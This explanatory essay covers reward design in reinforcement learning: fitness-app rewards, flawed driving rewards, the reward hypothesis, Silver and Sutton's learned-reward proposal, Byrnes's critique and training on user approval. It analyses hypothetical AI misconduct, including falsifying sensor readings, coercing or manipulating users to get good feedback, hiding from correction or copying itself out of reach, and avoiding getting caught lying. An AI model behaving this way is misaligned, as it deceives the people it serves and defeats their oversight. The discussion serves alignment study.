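# Learning a reward from a stated human goal without hand-written metrics

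## From a stated goal to a reward a machine can maximise

Reward design means turning something a person wants, such as "improve my fitness", into a number that a machine can learn to maximise. A human trainer fills in the details of that goal from experience, but a learning program cannot start until someone or something decides which measurements count and how to weight them. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose adapting the reward to each user's goal, and for fitness they mention heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. The user's stated goal doesn't specify any of these measurements, or how many steps should make up for a bad night's sleep.

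In *reinforcement learning*, a system improves by trial and error. It observes its situation, acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. It picks actions using a rule called its *policy*. The rewards are calculated by another rule, the *reward function*, which traditionally a person has to write.

HeartSteps, a phone app from a clinical trial, shows what these words look like in use. *Did we personalize?* (2023) describes a version for people with stage 1 hypertension, with 91 users. At each decision point the app took in such things as the user's location, the temperature and the number of steps in the previous half hour, and then either sent a suggestion to be active or stayed silent. Its reward was the logarithm of the user's step count over the next 30 minutes. (With a logarithm, doubling a short walk earns about as much as doubling a long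 one.)

In general a reinforcement learner aims at the expected total of its rewards over time, which researchers call the *return*:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the next, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The total matters because an action that raises the immediate reward can lower later ones. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) warns that a HeartSteps app that intervenes too often burdens its users, who get used to the messages and disengage.

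Steps in the next half hour are a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. They stand in for physical activity, which itself stands in for fitness, but *How Lifestyle Factors Affect Cognitive and Executive Function and the Ability* points out that more activity does not necessarily bring more fitness. Fitness includes endurance, muscular strength, flexibility and body composition, most of which a step counter does not measure. Specialists have no single fixed definition of fitness either. *Contemporary concepts in 'exercise as medicine' and related fields* treats it as a broad set of bodily attributes, some tied to health and some to skill, and the meaning of the word has shifted over the centuries. The HeartSteps researchers could also have chosen other measures. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* lists later step counts, how users feel about physical activity,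 and how much they engage with the app. A system trained on engagement could score well with a user who checks the app all day but does not exercise.

### Quantities, weights and checks

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) breaks the problem into steps for self-driving cars. Someone has to identify everything that matters about a drive, express each item as a quantity, combine the quantities into a single number, and check whether the result agrees with what passengers, pedestrians, regulators and others want. Knox and colleagues could find no rigorous method for that final check.

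The fitness example splits in the same way. A simple reward for one day might be

R = w₁ × (fall in resting heart rate) + w₂ × (hours slept) + w₃ × (thousands of steps)

The quantities in brackets are *features*, the inputs to the reward function, and somebody has to find them. Combining them means choosing the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, and deciding whether a weighted sum is the right form. The ninth hour of sleep is probably worth less than the sixth, and a fixed weight on hours slept cannot express that. If w₂ and w₃ both equal 1, an hour of sleep counts as much as a thousand steps, so the app gets a higher reward if it wakes its user an hour early to walk two thousand steps. Checking the reward means finding out whether the user would accept that trade.

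Doing one of these tasks well cannot always make up for a mistake in another. If the reward has no feature for injuries, no choice of weights will make the app avoid them. Knox and colleagues, following earlier work on AI safety, note that omitting an attribute from a reward function in effect expresses indifference to it.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) explicitly separates choosing features from learning their weights. In its example of setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, the procedure first chooses features such as the share of the population in critical condition, the severity of the current rules and hospital capacity. It then learns the weights from judgements about which of two imagined outcomes is better. The paper evaluates the procedure by testing whether the learned reward ranks sequences of events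 in the same order as a reference reward.

### What goes wrong with metrics written by hand

A designer who writes a metric by hand makes several choices at once, mostly without noticing. By choosing "Log steps over 30 minutes", the designer decides which quantity matters, gives every other quantity a weight of zero, and leaves the check to whoever looks at the results.

Knox and colleagues asked researchers how they had designed their driving rewards and received answers about eight papers. In all eight cases, the researchers had used some version of the same routine: they wrote a weighted sum, trained a driving policy on it, watched how it drove, and changed the weights or terms until they judged the driving satisfactory. This routine can fit the reward to one algorithm and one length of training, and its effects in other settings are unknown.

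Knox and colleagues tested the resulting reward functions on an easy comparison between two outcomes. In one, the car travels normally until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Any sensible group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car. Seven of the nine published reward functions for which they could do the calculation scored the crash higher, because the credit for half a journey outweighed the penalty for a collision. The other two failed a stricter test, which calculates how many crashes the successful trips can offset under a given reward function. By that measure, none of the nine required safer driving than a rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard.

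A reward has to be learnable as well as right, and these requirements conflict, so it would be unfair to blame flawed rewards on carelessness. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) explains that a reward for task completion alone may match the designer's intent but come too rarely for a system to learn from, while a reward with frequent hints is easier to optimise but may encourage the wrong behaviour. An app that earns its reward only when the user finishes a marathon will learn nothing for months. Rewarding it for each long run would let it learn sooner, but long runs are not what the user asked for. At least 13 of the 19 driving papers that Knox and colleagues surveyed included such hints. One was a penalty for changing lanes, which would count against a car that moved over to avoid an erratic driver.

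Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the underlying point about monetary policy in 1975. For example, step counts may track fitness fairly well when nobody is pushing people to take more steps, but may track it much less well once an app has learned tricks for raising the count.

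Hand-written rewards work where success is clearly defined, as in games with scores. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) notes that mathematics problems with final answers and code with unit tests also provide rewards that can be used directly for training, but that open-ended office work provides none, so constructing the reward becomes the harder problem. The paper describes a weekly report that gives a completion rate of 92% when the source data give 78%. A test that only checks whether the file exists will pass this report, and a language model that grades it as a whole may pass it too. The person who commissioned the report would reject it on seeing the two figures side by side, but would have struggled to list beforehand everything that could make a report bad.

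For many goals, people can recognise success more easily than they can define it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Almost anyone can tell whether a robot has done either job, but it is hard to define "clean" in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) attributes the difficulty to users having only an implicit understanding of their own objective. It proposes learning the reward from their feedback, and explicitly assumes that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. This assumption can fail when the whole output is a yes or a no, because judging the answer can then be as hard as producing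 it. Fitness is difficult for a different reason, since the outcome takes months to appear and the app must act today.

### Can one number carry a goal?

The argument so far assumes that a suitable number exists and that the difficulty is finding it. Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that whether this is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means.

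Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, fixed a meaning and worked out the consequences. They took a goal to be a ranking of possible histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, together with a ranking of gambles among histories. They then proved that a reward function that looks only at the latest experience can reproduce the ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions:

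- *Completeness.* Given any two options, the goal ranks one above the other or counts them as equally good. It never declines to compare.
- *Transitivity.* The ranking does not run in circles.
- *Independence.* If an apple is better than a banana, then a coin toss for an apple or chocolate is better than the same toss for a banana or chocolate. The shared alternative changes nothing.
- *Continuity.* Given a best, a middling and a worst option, some odds make a gamble between the best and the worst exactly as good as the middling one.
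- *Temporal γ-indifference.* Putting the same experience in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1. The factor may depend on that experience but not on what follows.

The first four are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee a score u for every whole history. The fifth is the new one, and it lets the score break up into step-by-step rewards. If a history begins with experience t and continues with h, then

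u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Someone whose ideal week alternates hard days with rest days violates the fifth condition. This person wants rest after a hard day and a hard session after a rest day, so no single score for "hard session today" works. This case is easy to fix by including yesterday's session in what the app observes, so that the score can depend on both days.

The theorem guarantees that a reward exists but doesn't specify it, though Bowling and colleagues give a procedure for building one from a person's preferences. The procedure sorts every possible experience by preference, along with every experience repeated twice, and then looks for break-even odds between the best and the worst. An app with 1,000 distinguishable observations and 10 possible actions has 10,000 such experiences, and the sorting alone would take roughly a quarter of a million comparisons. The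 result also covers cases where one party has the goal and another does the learning, such as a user and an app. In those cases, the reward may depend on things that only the user observes, such as a sore knee.

Goals with a hard limit can break the conditions. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) uses the example "run the Boston marathon without getting injured". Suppose a runner takes this to mean covering as many kilometres a week as possible while keeping the chance of injury at or below 10%. A hard plan offers 40 km with a 20% chance of injury, which is over the limit. A week off offers no kilometres and no risk. If the runner tosses a fair coin to choose between them, the expected distance is 20 km and the chance of injury is 10%, which is within the limit. The runner therefore prefers the coin toss to the week off, and the week off to the hard plan. No reward function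 can produce this ranking, because the expected reward of the coin toss is the average of the expected rewards of the two options, and an average cannot exceed both.

Penalising injuries does not solve the problem. If each injury subtracts λ kilometres from the score, the hard plan scores 40 − 0.2λ and the week off scores 0. The learner chooses the hard plan every week when λ is below 200 and the week off when it is above 200. At exactly 200 all three options tie, so no value of λ makes the coin toss the single best option. Bowling and colleagues give a different example with the same structure and show that such goals can violate continuity as well as independence.

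People do state limits this way, though this runner may be confused and perhaps should say what gain would justify an injury. Bodies may work similarly. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that because bodily variables have lethal limits, a drive such as hunger sets a minimum to meet more than a quantity to maximise. A designer who accepts the runner's cap as stated can keep it outside the reward as a separate constraint. Abel and Ho list constrained objectives among several ways of writing goals that can express more than an ordinary reward function can.

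Completeness may be the condition that ordinary goals are least likely to meet. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that writing a goal as a reward rules out values that can't be compared. A person who wants to be fitter may have no view on how much endurance a gain in flexibility is worth, which is different from thinking the two equally valuable. Any reward function that includes both will still set an exchange rate between them.

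## Combining measured signals into a reward and correcting it from user feedback

Someone had to choose the three weights in the fitness formula. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose having a neural network choose them instead, setting different weights for each user and adjusting them as the user reacts. Silver worked on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and Sutton co-wrote the field's standard textbook.

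An *agent* is a system that acts according to a policy. The network takes in the agent's interactions with its user and its observations of its environment, and outputs a single number, the reward. For a fitness goal, the reward would combine several signals, but for "help me learn Spanish" it might just be the user's exam results. While the agent learns, the user reports how satisfied they are, and a training process uses those reports to adjust the network so that it selects better signals or combines them better.

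Silver and Sutton describe this idea in two paragraphs of a position paper, with no algorithm or experiment. They don't explain how the network would link fitness to resting heart rate rather than to share prices before it receives any feedback. They call the idea a sketch and add that other approaches may also work.

### Judging advice before anyone has followed it

Silver and Sutton base their proposal on a criticism of how companies train language models. Typically, an expert rates an answer or picks the best of several. They call this "human prejudgement" because the expert rates a health agent's advice before anyone has followed it, so the rating reflects only what the expert expects to happen. If an unusual exercise plan works well but looks wrong to experts, an agent trained on their ratings will learn to avoid it. Silver and Sutton conclude that such an agent usually can't surpass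 what its raters already appreciate.

Silver and Sutton want *grounded* rewards, which come from measuring the effects of an action. Reinforcement learning had such rewards in its successes at chess, Go and video games, where the game itself provided the score. They list more than twenty kinds of signal an agent might use, from profit and error rates to hunger and "likes". An agent working on global warming could use carbon dioxide measurements, and one looking for a stronger material could combine readings such as tensile strength from a simulator.

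A reward from a person can still be grounded if they judge an action after its consequences rather than before. For example, a user's report of how a cake tasted or how tired they feel after a workout is grounded, but an expert's opinion of the cake's recipe is not.

Feedback on results is hard to separate from prejudgement when a goal takes months to reach. A user who rates a fitness plan in its second week has felt the sore legs but not the extra endurance, so the rating is partly a report and partly a guess about whether the plan will work. That guess is a prejudgement by someone with less expertise than the raters Silver and Sutton wanted to do without. Feedback after six months would be better grounded, but each correction to the network would then be delayed by six months.

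In Silver and Sutton's new proposal, sensors supply most of the data and the user supplies occasional corrections, so a little human feedback could direct a lot of learning. Silver, Sutton and two colleagues argued in 2021 that maximising even a single reward might produce broad intelligence, because reaching a simple goal in a complex world takes many skills. But users could not steer an agent trained on one signal alone, without their feedback, towards their own goals.

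### Two levels of learning

Silver and Sutton describe their scheme as bi-level, or *two-level*, optimisation. The lower level maximises a reward built from measured signals, and the upper level maximises user feedback. They put this in words only, but it is easy enough to write down. Let g be the stated goal, xₜ the measured signals at time t, and uₜ what the user has said or done. Let η (eta) stand for all the adjustable numbers inside the reward network. The reward at time t is

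rₜ = R(g, xₜ, uₜ; η)

The policy has adjustable numbers of its own, θ (theta). The inner level trains the policy on the current reward:

θ̂(η) = the θ that maximises the expected return

The outer level adjusts the reward:

η̂ = the η that maximises F(θ̂(η))

where F is the feedback that users give, on average, to an agent with that policy. The user never rates the reward function. They rate what the agent did, and the outer level has to work out which change to the reward would have made the agent do something better.

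The simplest way to turn the measured signals into a reward is to try several reward functions, train a policy on each, and keep the one whose policy gets the best feedback. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes how researchers already do this by hand. Each attempt requires a full round of training, which is tolerable in a simulator but very slow with people trying to get fit.

A faster way is to calculate how a small change in the reward would change the feedback. Take a single training step, in which the policy moves a distance α in the direction that raises its expected return J:

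θ′ = θ + α × ∂J/∂θ

The reward helped to determine J, so the new policy θ′ depends on η. By the chain rule,

∂F/∂η = ∂F/∂θ′ × ∂θ′/∂η

The factor ∂F/∂θ′ is how feedback would change if the policy changed, which the system has to estimate from users' ratings of the new policy. The factor ∂θ′/∂η is how the training step would have differed under a slightly different reward, which the system can calculate. The outer level then moves η slightly in the direction of their product, which researchers call a *meta-gradient*. To save memory, they usually trace it back through only a few training steps, so the outer level misses effects of the reward that take longer to appear.

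A simpler option is to train the network to predict the user's satisfaction and use that prediction as the agent's reward. But the agent then maximises predicted approval, and the measured signals only help make the prediction.

### Three fitness plans

Suppose the app measures the fall in resting heart rate, the hours slept and the steps taken, and rescales each one so that 0 is the user's usual level and 1 is a large improvement. The app can follow a moderate exercise plan, push for extra walking even when it reduces sleep, or falsify the readings. The network starts with most of the weight on steps.

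| Plan | Heart rate | Sleep | Steps | Score with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate exercise | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Extra walking, less sleep | 0.3 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Falsified readings | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If the falsified readings are excluded, extra walking scores higher than moderate exercise, 0.79 to 0.43, when most of the weight is on steps. With equal weights on all the signals, moderate exercise scores higher, 0.50 to 0.30. If heart rate and sleep have equal weights, the order switches when the weight on steps drops below one half.

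User feedback can find such a correction without anyone mentioning sleep. Suppose the trained app picks each plan with a probability proportional to eᴿ, where R is the plan's score, so that higher-scoring plans are likelier but not certain. (If it always picked the top plan, a small change in the weights would usually change nothing, and the outer level would have no slope to follow.) The user gives moderate exercise a 1 and extra walking a 0. If p is the chance that the app picks moderate exercise, the slope of the expected feedback with respect to the three weights is

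p(1 − p) × [(0.5, 0.6, 0.4) − (0.3, −0.4, 1.0)] = p(1 − p) × (0.2, 1.0, −0.6)

The starting weights make p about 0.41, so the slope is roughly (0.05, 0.24, −0.15). The weight on sleep rises fastest, because the two plans differ most on sleep, and the weight on steps falls. Two updates with step size 1 bring the weights to about (0.20, 0.59, 0.50). Moderate exercise then scores 0.66 and extra walking 0.33.

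Falsified readings are another matter. Their lead over moderate exercise is

1.5w₁ + 1.4w₂ + 1.6w₃

and their lead over extra walking is

1.7w₁ + 2.4w₂ + 1.0w₃

Both are positive whenever no weight is negative and at least one is above zero. No amount of reweighting makes an honest plan win.

If the user discovers that the readings are falsified and gives the plan a 0, the outer level lowers all three weights at once, because the falsified plan scores higher than moderate exercise on every signal. If the weights reach zero, the app scores all plans equally. If they become negative, it stops favouring falsified readings but also rewards poor sleep. If the user doesn't discover the falsification, they see good readings and may well give the plan a 1.

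A neural network can compute more complicated functions than a weighted sum, but this gives limited protection against falsified readings. Any reward that rises when a signal improves will rank the falsified readings first. Capping each signal at 1 turns the falsified readings (2, 2, 2) into (1, 1, 1), which neither honest plan beats on any signal. If a rule rejects readings of 2 as implausible, the app can still report 1.1. The network needs some input that the app can't falsify, perhaps a fitness test at a clinic. Silver and Sutton's network could take such an input, since they don't restrict it to wearable sensors, but somebody would have to think of it and keep the app from interfering with it.

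### Rewards that help a learner get somewhere else

In a footnote, Silver and Sutton also describe user feedback as the agent's one overall reward. In this view, the reward built from measured signals is an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent constructs because following it leads to better feedback. The term comes from psychology, where an intrinsically motivated activity is one that people do for its own sake, such as play. The footnote cites 2004 work by Nuttapong Chentanez, Andrew Barto and Satinder Singh, who rewarded a simulated agent for surprising events so that it would learn skills it could use later.

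Singh, Richard Lewis and Barto turned this into a general theory in 2009. They compared a designer to evolution. Evolution's measure is reproductive success, but it equips animals with hunger, pain and curiosity. They defined the *optimal reward* as the one that leads a given learner to the highest value of the designer's measure across the environments it may encounter. If user feedback replaces that measure, the definition becomes the outer level above.

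In one simulation, Singh, Lewis and Barto placed an agent on a small grid with food in one place and water in another. The agent could not eat while thirsty, and its score counted only the time it spent without hunger. They searched over reward functions and found that the best ones also took thirst into account, even though the score did not. Like the hints for self-driving cars, a reward for drinking helped the agent learn something useful in its limited time.

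So the best reward to train on need not be an accurate statement of the goal, which makes it hard to infer a user's values from the trained network. The weights (0.20, 0.59, 0.50) show that the user prefers how an app with these weights behaves, not that the user cares more about sleep than about walking.

Meta-gradients came out of the same line of work. In 2010, Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis adjusted a reward by gradient steps while the agent was running. In 2018, Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Singh did so with neural networks on Atari video games, and Zhongwen Xu, Hado van Hasselt and Silver used a meta-gradient to tune the discount γ. These researchers had an outer measure, such as a game score, that a computer could read as often as needed. Users, by contrast, report their satisfaction infrequently, and their reports vary with mood and take some effort to give.

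Nobody seems to have published a system that does everything Silver and Sutton describe. Such a system would have to choose measured signals based on a goal stated in ordinary language, learn from those signals over a long period, and revise the choice from the user's feedback. HeartSteps learns from real step counts, but its designers fixed the reward in advance. The Atari agents revise their own rewards, but they have no user and no stated goal. Language models trained on human ratings have both, but the ratings mostly replace measurements.

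### Correction as a safety measure

Silver and Sutton also claim that an adjustable reward would be safer than a fixed one. They use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips until it has used up the planet. They argue that if the reward were adjustable, signs of human concern would change the machine's goal long before that. People also set targets for each other and revise them when someone games them or neglects long-term well-being.

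They caution that, as with human goal-setting, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". (*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue.) They also accept that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in and may be harder to interpret.

Silver said much the same on a DeepMind podcast in April 2025. He imagined a system with the overall goal of supporting human well-being that picks up people's signals of distress and happiness. Once it made so many paperclips that people were upset, it would switch to a different combination of signals. He said he did not want to claim to have the answers, and that "we're not there yet".

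Correction by feedback depends on people seeing the harm while there is still time to undo it. In the fitness example, it works for extra walking, because the user feels tired within days, can say so, and recovers after a few nights of sleep. It works less well for an injury, which the user can report only after it happens, and it fails for falsified readings that the user never notices.

### Byrnes's objections

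The most detailed criticism came later that month from Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on aligning reinforcement-learning agents. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will probably learn by reinforcement, but he thinks their plan for its rewards would produce an agent that doesn't care whether people live or die.

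He first describes how a powerful agent could exploit the reward. If the reward depends on heart rate, sleep and steps, the agent could raise it by threatening to kill the user unless they exercise. It could also take the step counter off the user's wrist and attach it to a paint shaker, or drug the user and count the result as sleep. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could steal money to pay for tutors or bribe the examiner.

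He then considers the two levels of the proposal. As he reads it, a small learning system inside the reward function sets perhaps 100 coefficients, one for each real-world input, guided by a user who presses "good" or "bad". If every setting of the coefficients leads to dangerous behaviour, a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help. He calls the space of possible rewards a "snake pit". The fitness example is a small case of this. User feedback changed which of the two honest plans ranked higher, but falsifying the readings ranked above both throughout.

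Byrnes goes through examples and invites Silver to write down a better reward, promising to show how an agent could exploit it. This does not prove that every possible reward is bad. The arithmetic supports his objection where the reward rises with signals that the agent can corrupt. It also shows that the objection holds only if the agent can carry out the plan that falsifies them. A phone app that only chooses between a walking suggestion and silence can't attach anything to a paint shaker, even if doing so would score well.

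An agent can also exploit the user feedback. If the reward counts signs of happiness and distress, an agent can increase it by forcing people to look happy, or by altering them until they are happy. Byrnes thinks Silver's podcast answer only moves the problem, because the agent could manipulate the person instead of the step counter.

In the footnote's version, the agent has a reason to influence the feedback because feedback is its overall goal. In the two-level version, which Byrnes doubts is equivalent, the agent pursues only the current reward, and a separate process uses the feedback to adjust that reward. The agent's future rewards still depend on that process, so an agent that plans far ahead has a motive to manage its user in this version too. If it judges the future by its current reward, it will want to prevent complaints that would change that reward. If it wants as much reward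 as possible whatever the source, it will want feedback that makes the reward easy to earn. A system that looks only half an hour ahead mostly lacks this motive.

His third objection is that correction will stop working once an agent plans well enough to foresee it. Researchers today correct an agent much as the designers of driving rewards did, by watching it, changing the reward and training it again. Silver and Sutton's outer level in effect automates this routine. Byrnes calls it "the usual agent debugging loop" and expects it to keep working for quite a while. But just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects its makers to interfere will hide what it is doing or copy itself somewhere they can't reach. Signs of trouble might appear earlier, such as clumsy attempts at concealment, but Byrnes fears that developers would train these away and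 believe they had solved the problem.

### A flawed reward and a wrongly generalised goal

These objections mostly concern a *flawed reward*, one that is given for something its designer didn't want. Byrnes distinguishes this from a *wrongly generalised goal*, which can arise even when the reward is right. An agent receives the reward only after it acts, so it judges a plan by a learned estimate of how much reward the plan will bring, called a *value function*. This estimate is based on past experience and can be badly wrong about something new.

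His example is a person who refuses to try an addictive drug. The brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug, but the person acts on a learned estimate that taking it would be bad. Some people go further and alter their own reward. For example, a person with alcoholism may take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. This is good for the person, but a programmer who had written the reward function would find that the agent had overridden it.

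Suppose the fitness app was trained over one summer, when users who walked in parks earned high rewards. The app may have learned to prioritize parks over walking, and in January it may send people to an icy park. Correcting the reward after a user complains won't fix this, because the reward was already correct and what the app needs is training data from winter.

One commenter on Byrnes's post thought he had paid too much attention to flawed rewards and too little to generalisation. Byrnes replied that an agent which keeps learning usually corrects a wrong generalisation when acting on it brings a disappointing reward. He made two exceptions. If the action is irreversible, the correction comes too late, for example after a user has broken a hip on the ice. And if the agent avoids certain situations, it never finds out that it was wrong about them.

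### How much depends on a very capable agent

An agent can exploit a flawed reward without much intelligence. Byrnes mentions a simulated boat in the game *CoastRunners* that collected points by circling, on fire, and never followed the course. An agent needs power to coerce a user but not to influence feedback in milder ways, some of which have appeared in experiments on user approval. Even the simplest learner can generalise wrongly, but this becomes a catastrophe only when the learner can do something large and irreversible. An agent can anticipate and evade correction only if it understands its situation, makes long plans and can carry them out.

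Another commenter suggested that a defender of Silver might concede that his sketch is incomplete, but argue that alignment is an ordinary engineering problem and that researchers will have time to iterate on it before AI systems can do anything truly destructive. The commenter identified this as the central disagreement, which seems right. Byrnes accepts that iteration works on weaker systems but denies that it would work on an agent able to resist it. He adds that nobody knows yet whether a solution exists.

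One reply to the coercion objection was that an agent would form its values early, when trying to force good feedback would only bring it bad feedback. Byrnes responded that in chess, a self-taught program like DeepMind's AlphaZero learns early that losing its queen is bad, but still finds positions where giving up the queen wins the game. He expects an agent that explores widely enough to run a company to get past its early lessons in the same way. This is a fair point about strong learners, but it leaves open how much an agent could practise coercion before somebody noticed.

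The longest exchange was about whether reward hacking would also hold back capability. AlphaZero trained on games it could not cheat at. A commenter argued that research has no such protection, so agents rewarded for papers that look good would write papers that look good but don't work, and companies would have to solve reward hacking before they could build anything dangerous. Byrnes thought companies could easily get around this by giving the user a reward button and telling them to press it only when they are sure, for example after the agent has earned a billion dollars and the money has sat in the bank for a while. Such rewards would be rare, but he expects future algorithms to be able to learn from rare rewards.

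A fitness user could do the same by withholding the reward until a clinic has measured the improvement. This would remove much of the guesswork from the second-week rating and prevent simple falsification. Byrnes thinks the button would work commercially until the agent became able to seize it. He doesn't think it would work for alignment research, where experts have disagreed for years about which arguments are right and an agent could earn the reward by being convincing.

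Sutton replied to Byrnes on X within about a day. In an earlier talk, he had asked more generally whether people were projecting a threat onto AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes points out that Silver and Sutton themselves make predictions about future AI in their paper by reasoning about algorithms, and that their critics are entitled to do the same. He is right, but Sutton's question also applies to Byrnes's confidence. Byrnes describes how an agent that nobody has built would behave by default, and his argument depends on how accurately he pictures that agent.

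In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes explained why he didn't draw the same conclusion about the language models of that time. They got most of their abilities by imitating human writing, in which kindness is seldom a ploy. An agent that learns from reward alone doesn't imitate people, so it treats their considerate behavior only as information about how people behave. Byrnes added that his worry would extend to language models if reinforcement learning came to supply more of their abilities, and he thought reports of newer models lying and cheating already suggested this.

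### Getting caught

In December 2025 Byrnes published two posts asking researchers to study reward functions as a separate subject. He estimates in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He calls Silver and Sutton's analysis "cursory and flawed", but credits them for offering one, since most researchers in the area don't.

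According to the post, a penalty for lying is in practice the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, even though only the first sounds sensible, because the reward function can respond only to lies that somebody detects. Likewise, a user who punishes the app on discovering falsified readings encourages it to falsify more carefully as much as to stop.

*Reward Function Design* (2025), the companion post, traces this to rewards that depend only on outward behaviour and the state of the world, which Byrnes calls "behaviorist" rewards. They include nearly every reward in the research literature, and all the signals on Silver and Sutton's list except perhaps pleasure and pain. He thinks people also have rewards that depend partly on what they are thinking. Suppose an all-powerful being offers your spouse a cup of bubble tea if you let it destroy a planet of happy aliens, and promises that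 nobody will ever know. Most people would refuse because the thought of the aliens dying is unpleasant in itself.

A designer who wanted to copy this would need a reward that depends on the agent's internal states. Curiosity rewards already go beyond outward behaviour, but Byrnes has no design for a reward that produces compassion. He also describes a dilemma about how long to keep adjusting an agent's desires. The longer training continues, the more closely they fit the reward, including its mistakes. If training stops early, the desires depend on the order of the agent's experiences and may not extend sensibly to new situations. Byrnes suspects that the brain avoids this by updating its sense of other people mainly when they are present, so people don't gradually unlearn compassion for friends who are out of sight.

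An agent might also game a reward based on reading its thoughts. A commenter on the April post suggested that it could learn to think in forms that the reward doesn't capture. Byrnes agreed that this was a real concern and gave compassion fatigue as a human example, in which people shut others out because feeling for them has become too hard. He did not think this made the problem unsolvable, since people have various ways of keeping the tendency in check that seem to work well enough.

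## What happens when user approval is the training signal

Silver and Sutton's two-level proposal relies on users to report how satisfied they are. Companies that run chatbots already collect such reports, and some train on them, so there is evidence about how training on approval affects a system's behaviour.

### What a company can record

The simplest form of approval is a rating, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. Few people give one, and those who do may not be representative of all users. A heart emoji on a message also takes little effort, but it may mean "thank you" or "goodbye" as easily as "this was correct". Continued use covers everybody, including people who never rate anything. However, it takes weeks to observe and is hard to trace to a particular answer, and people also come back out of habit.

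A company can also look at what users do next. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its programming model Composer this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes turning users' reactions into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. A kept edit is better evidence than a heart because the user has to keep working with the code, but the feedback usually arrives within an hour, too soon to reflect a bug that appears a month later.

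### Inferring satisfaction from behaviour

User behaviour can be an ambiguous sign of satisfaction. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, studied AI overviews, the generated summaries that search engines show above their ordinary results. In ordinary search, someone who spends more than 30 seconds on a page has probably found it useful. When an overview appears above the results, the same 30 seconds may mean that the overview failed to answer the question or that it made the user curious about something else.

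The researchers collected 6,589 searches from about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine, who rated the overview from 1 to 5 in a pop-up. For each search, a language model receives the query, the overview and about four pieces of behaviour, such as how long the overview stayed on screen, what the user clicked and whether they searched again. The model must first decide whether each piece suggests satisfaction, dissatisfaction or neither, then predict the rating.

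To find out which behaviours matter, a stronger language model first analyses each training search five times. The procedure keeps the analyses that arrived at the user's real rating and takes the majority view of what each behaviour meant. It then removes one behaviour at a time and has the stronger model estimate the rating again, three times with the behaviour and three times without:

Δ = | average estimate without the behaviour − average estimate with it |

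A behaviour counts as influential if Δ is at least 1 on the five-point scale. Training rewards the smaller model for predicting the rating and for interpreting the influential behaviours correctly.

One user searched for "Conference poster layout", had the overview on screen for 42.6 seconds, and then searched for a two-column poster and a colour scheme. The user ticked "Too Verbose" and left "Not What I Wanted" blank, although this behaviour could have meant that the overview was thorough but missed the point. The trained model identified the complaint about length, but a version trained without the reward for interpreting behaviour did not.

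The predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with the real ones. This fell to 0.43 without the removal test and 0.41 without any reward for interpreting behaviour. The method helps, but a correlation of 0.46 leaves nearly four fifths of the variation in ratings unexplained. The removal test shows what changes the stronger model's estimate, which may not be what satisfied the user. Wang and colleagues leave it to future work to use the predictions as a reward. Training an overview system on them would reward it for getting users to behave as if they were satisfied, for example by discouraging them from searching again.

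### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta has trained a chatbot on predicted user approval and tested it on the public. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the "Love Reaction", a heart that people can leave on a message from the Meta AI chatbot. About one message in a thousand gets one.

The researchers first checked whether hearts were related to lasting satisfaction, measured by whether new users were still active in their second week. When a user's first-day rate of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already like the chatbot may both leave hearts and come back. In that case, changing the chatbot to earn more hearts might not make more users stay.

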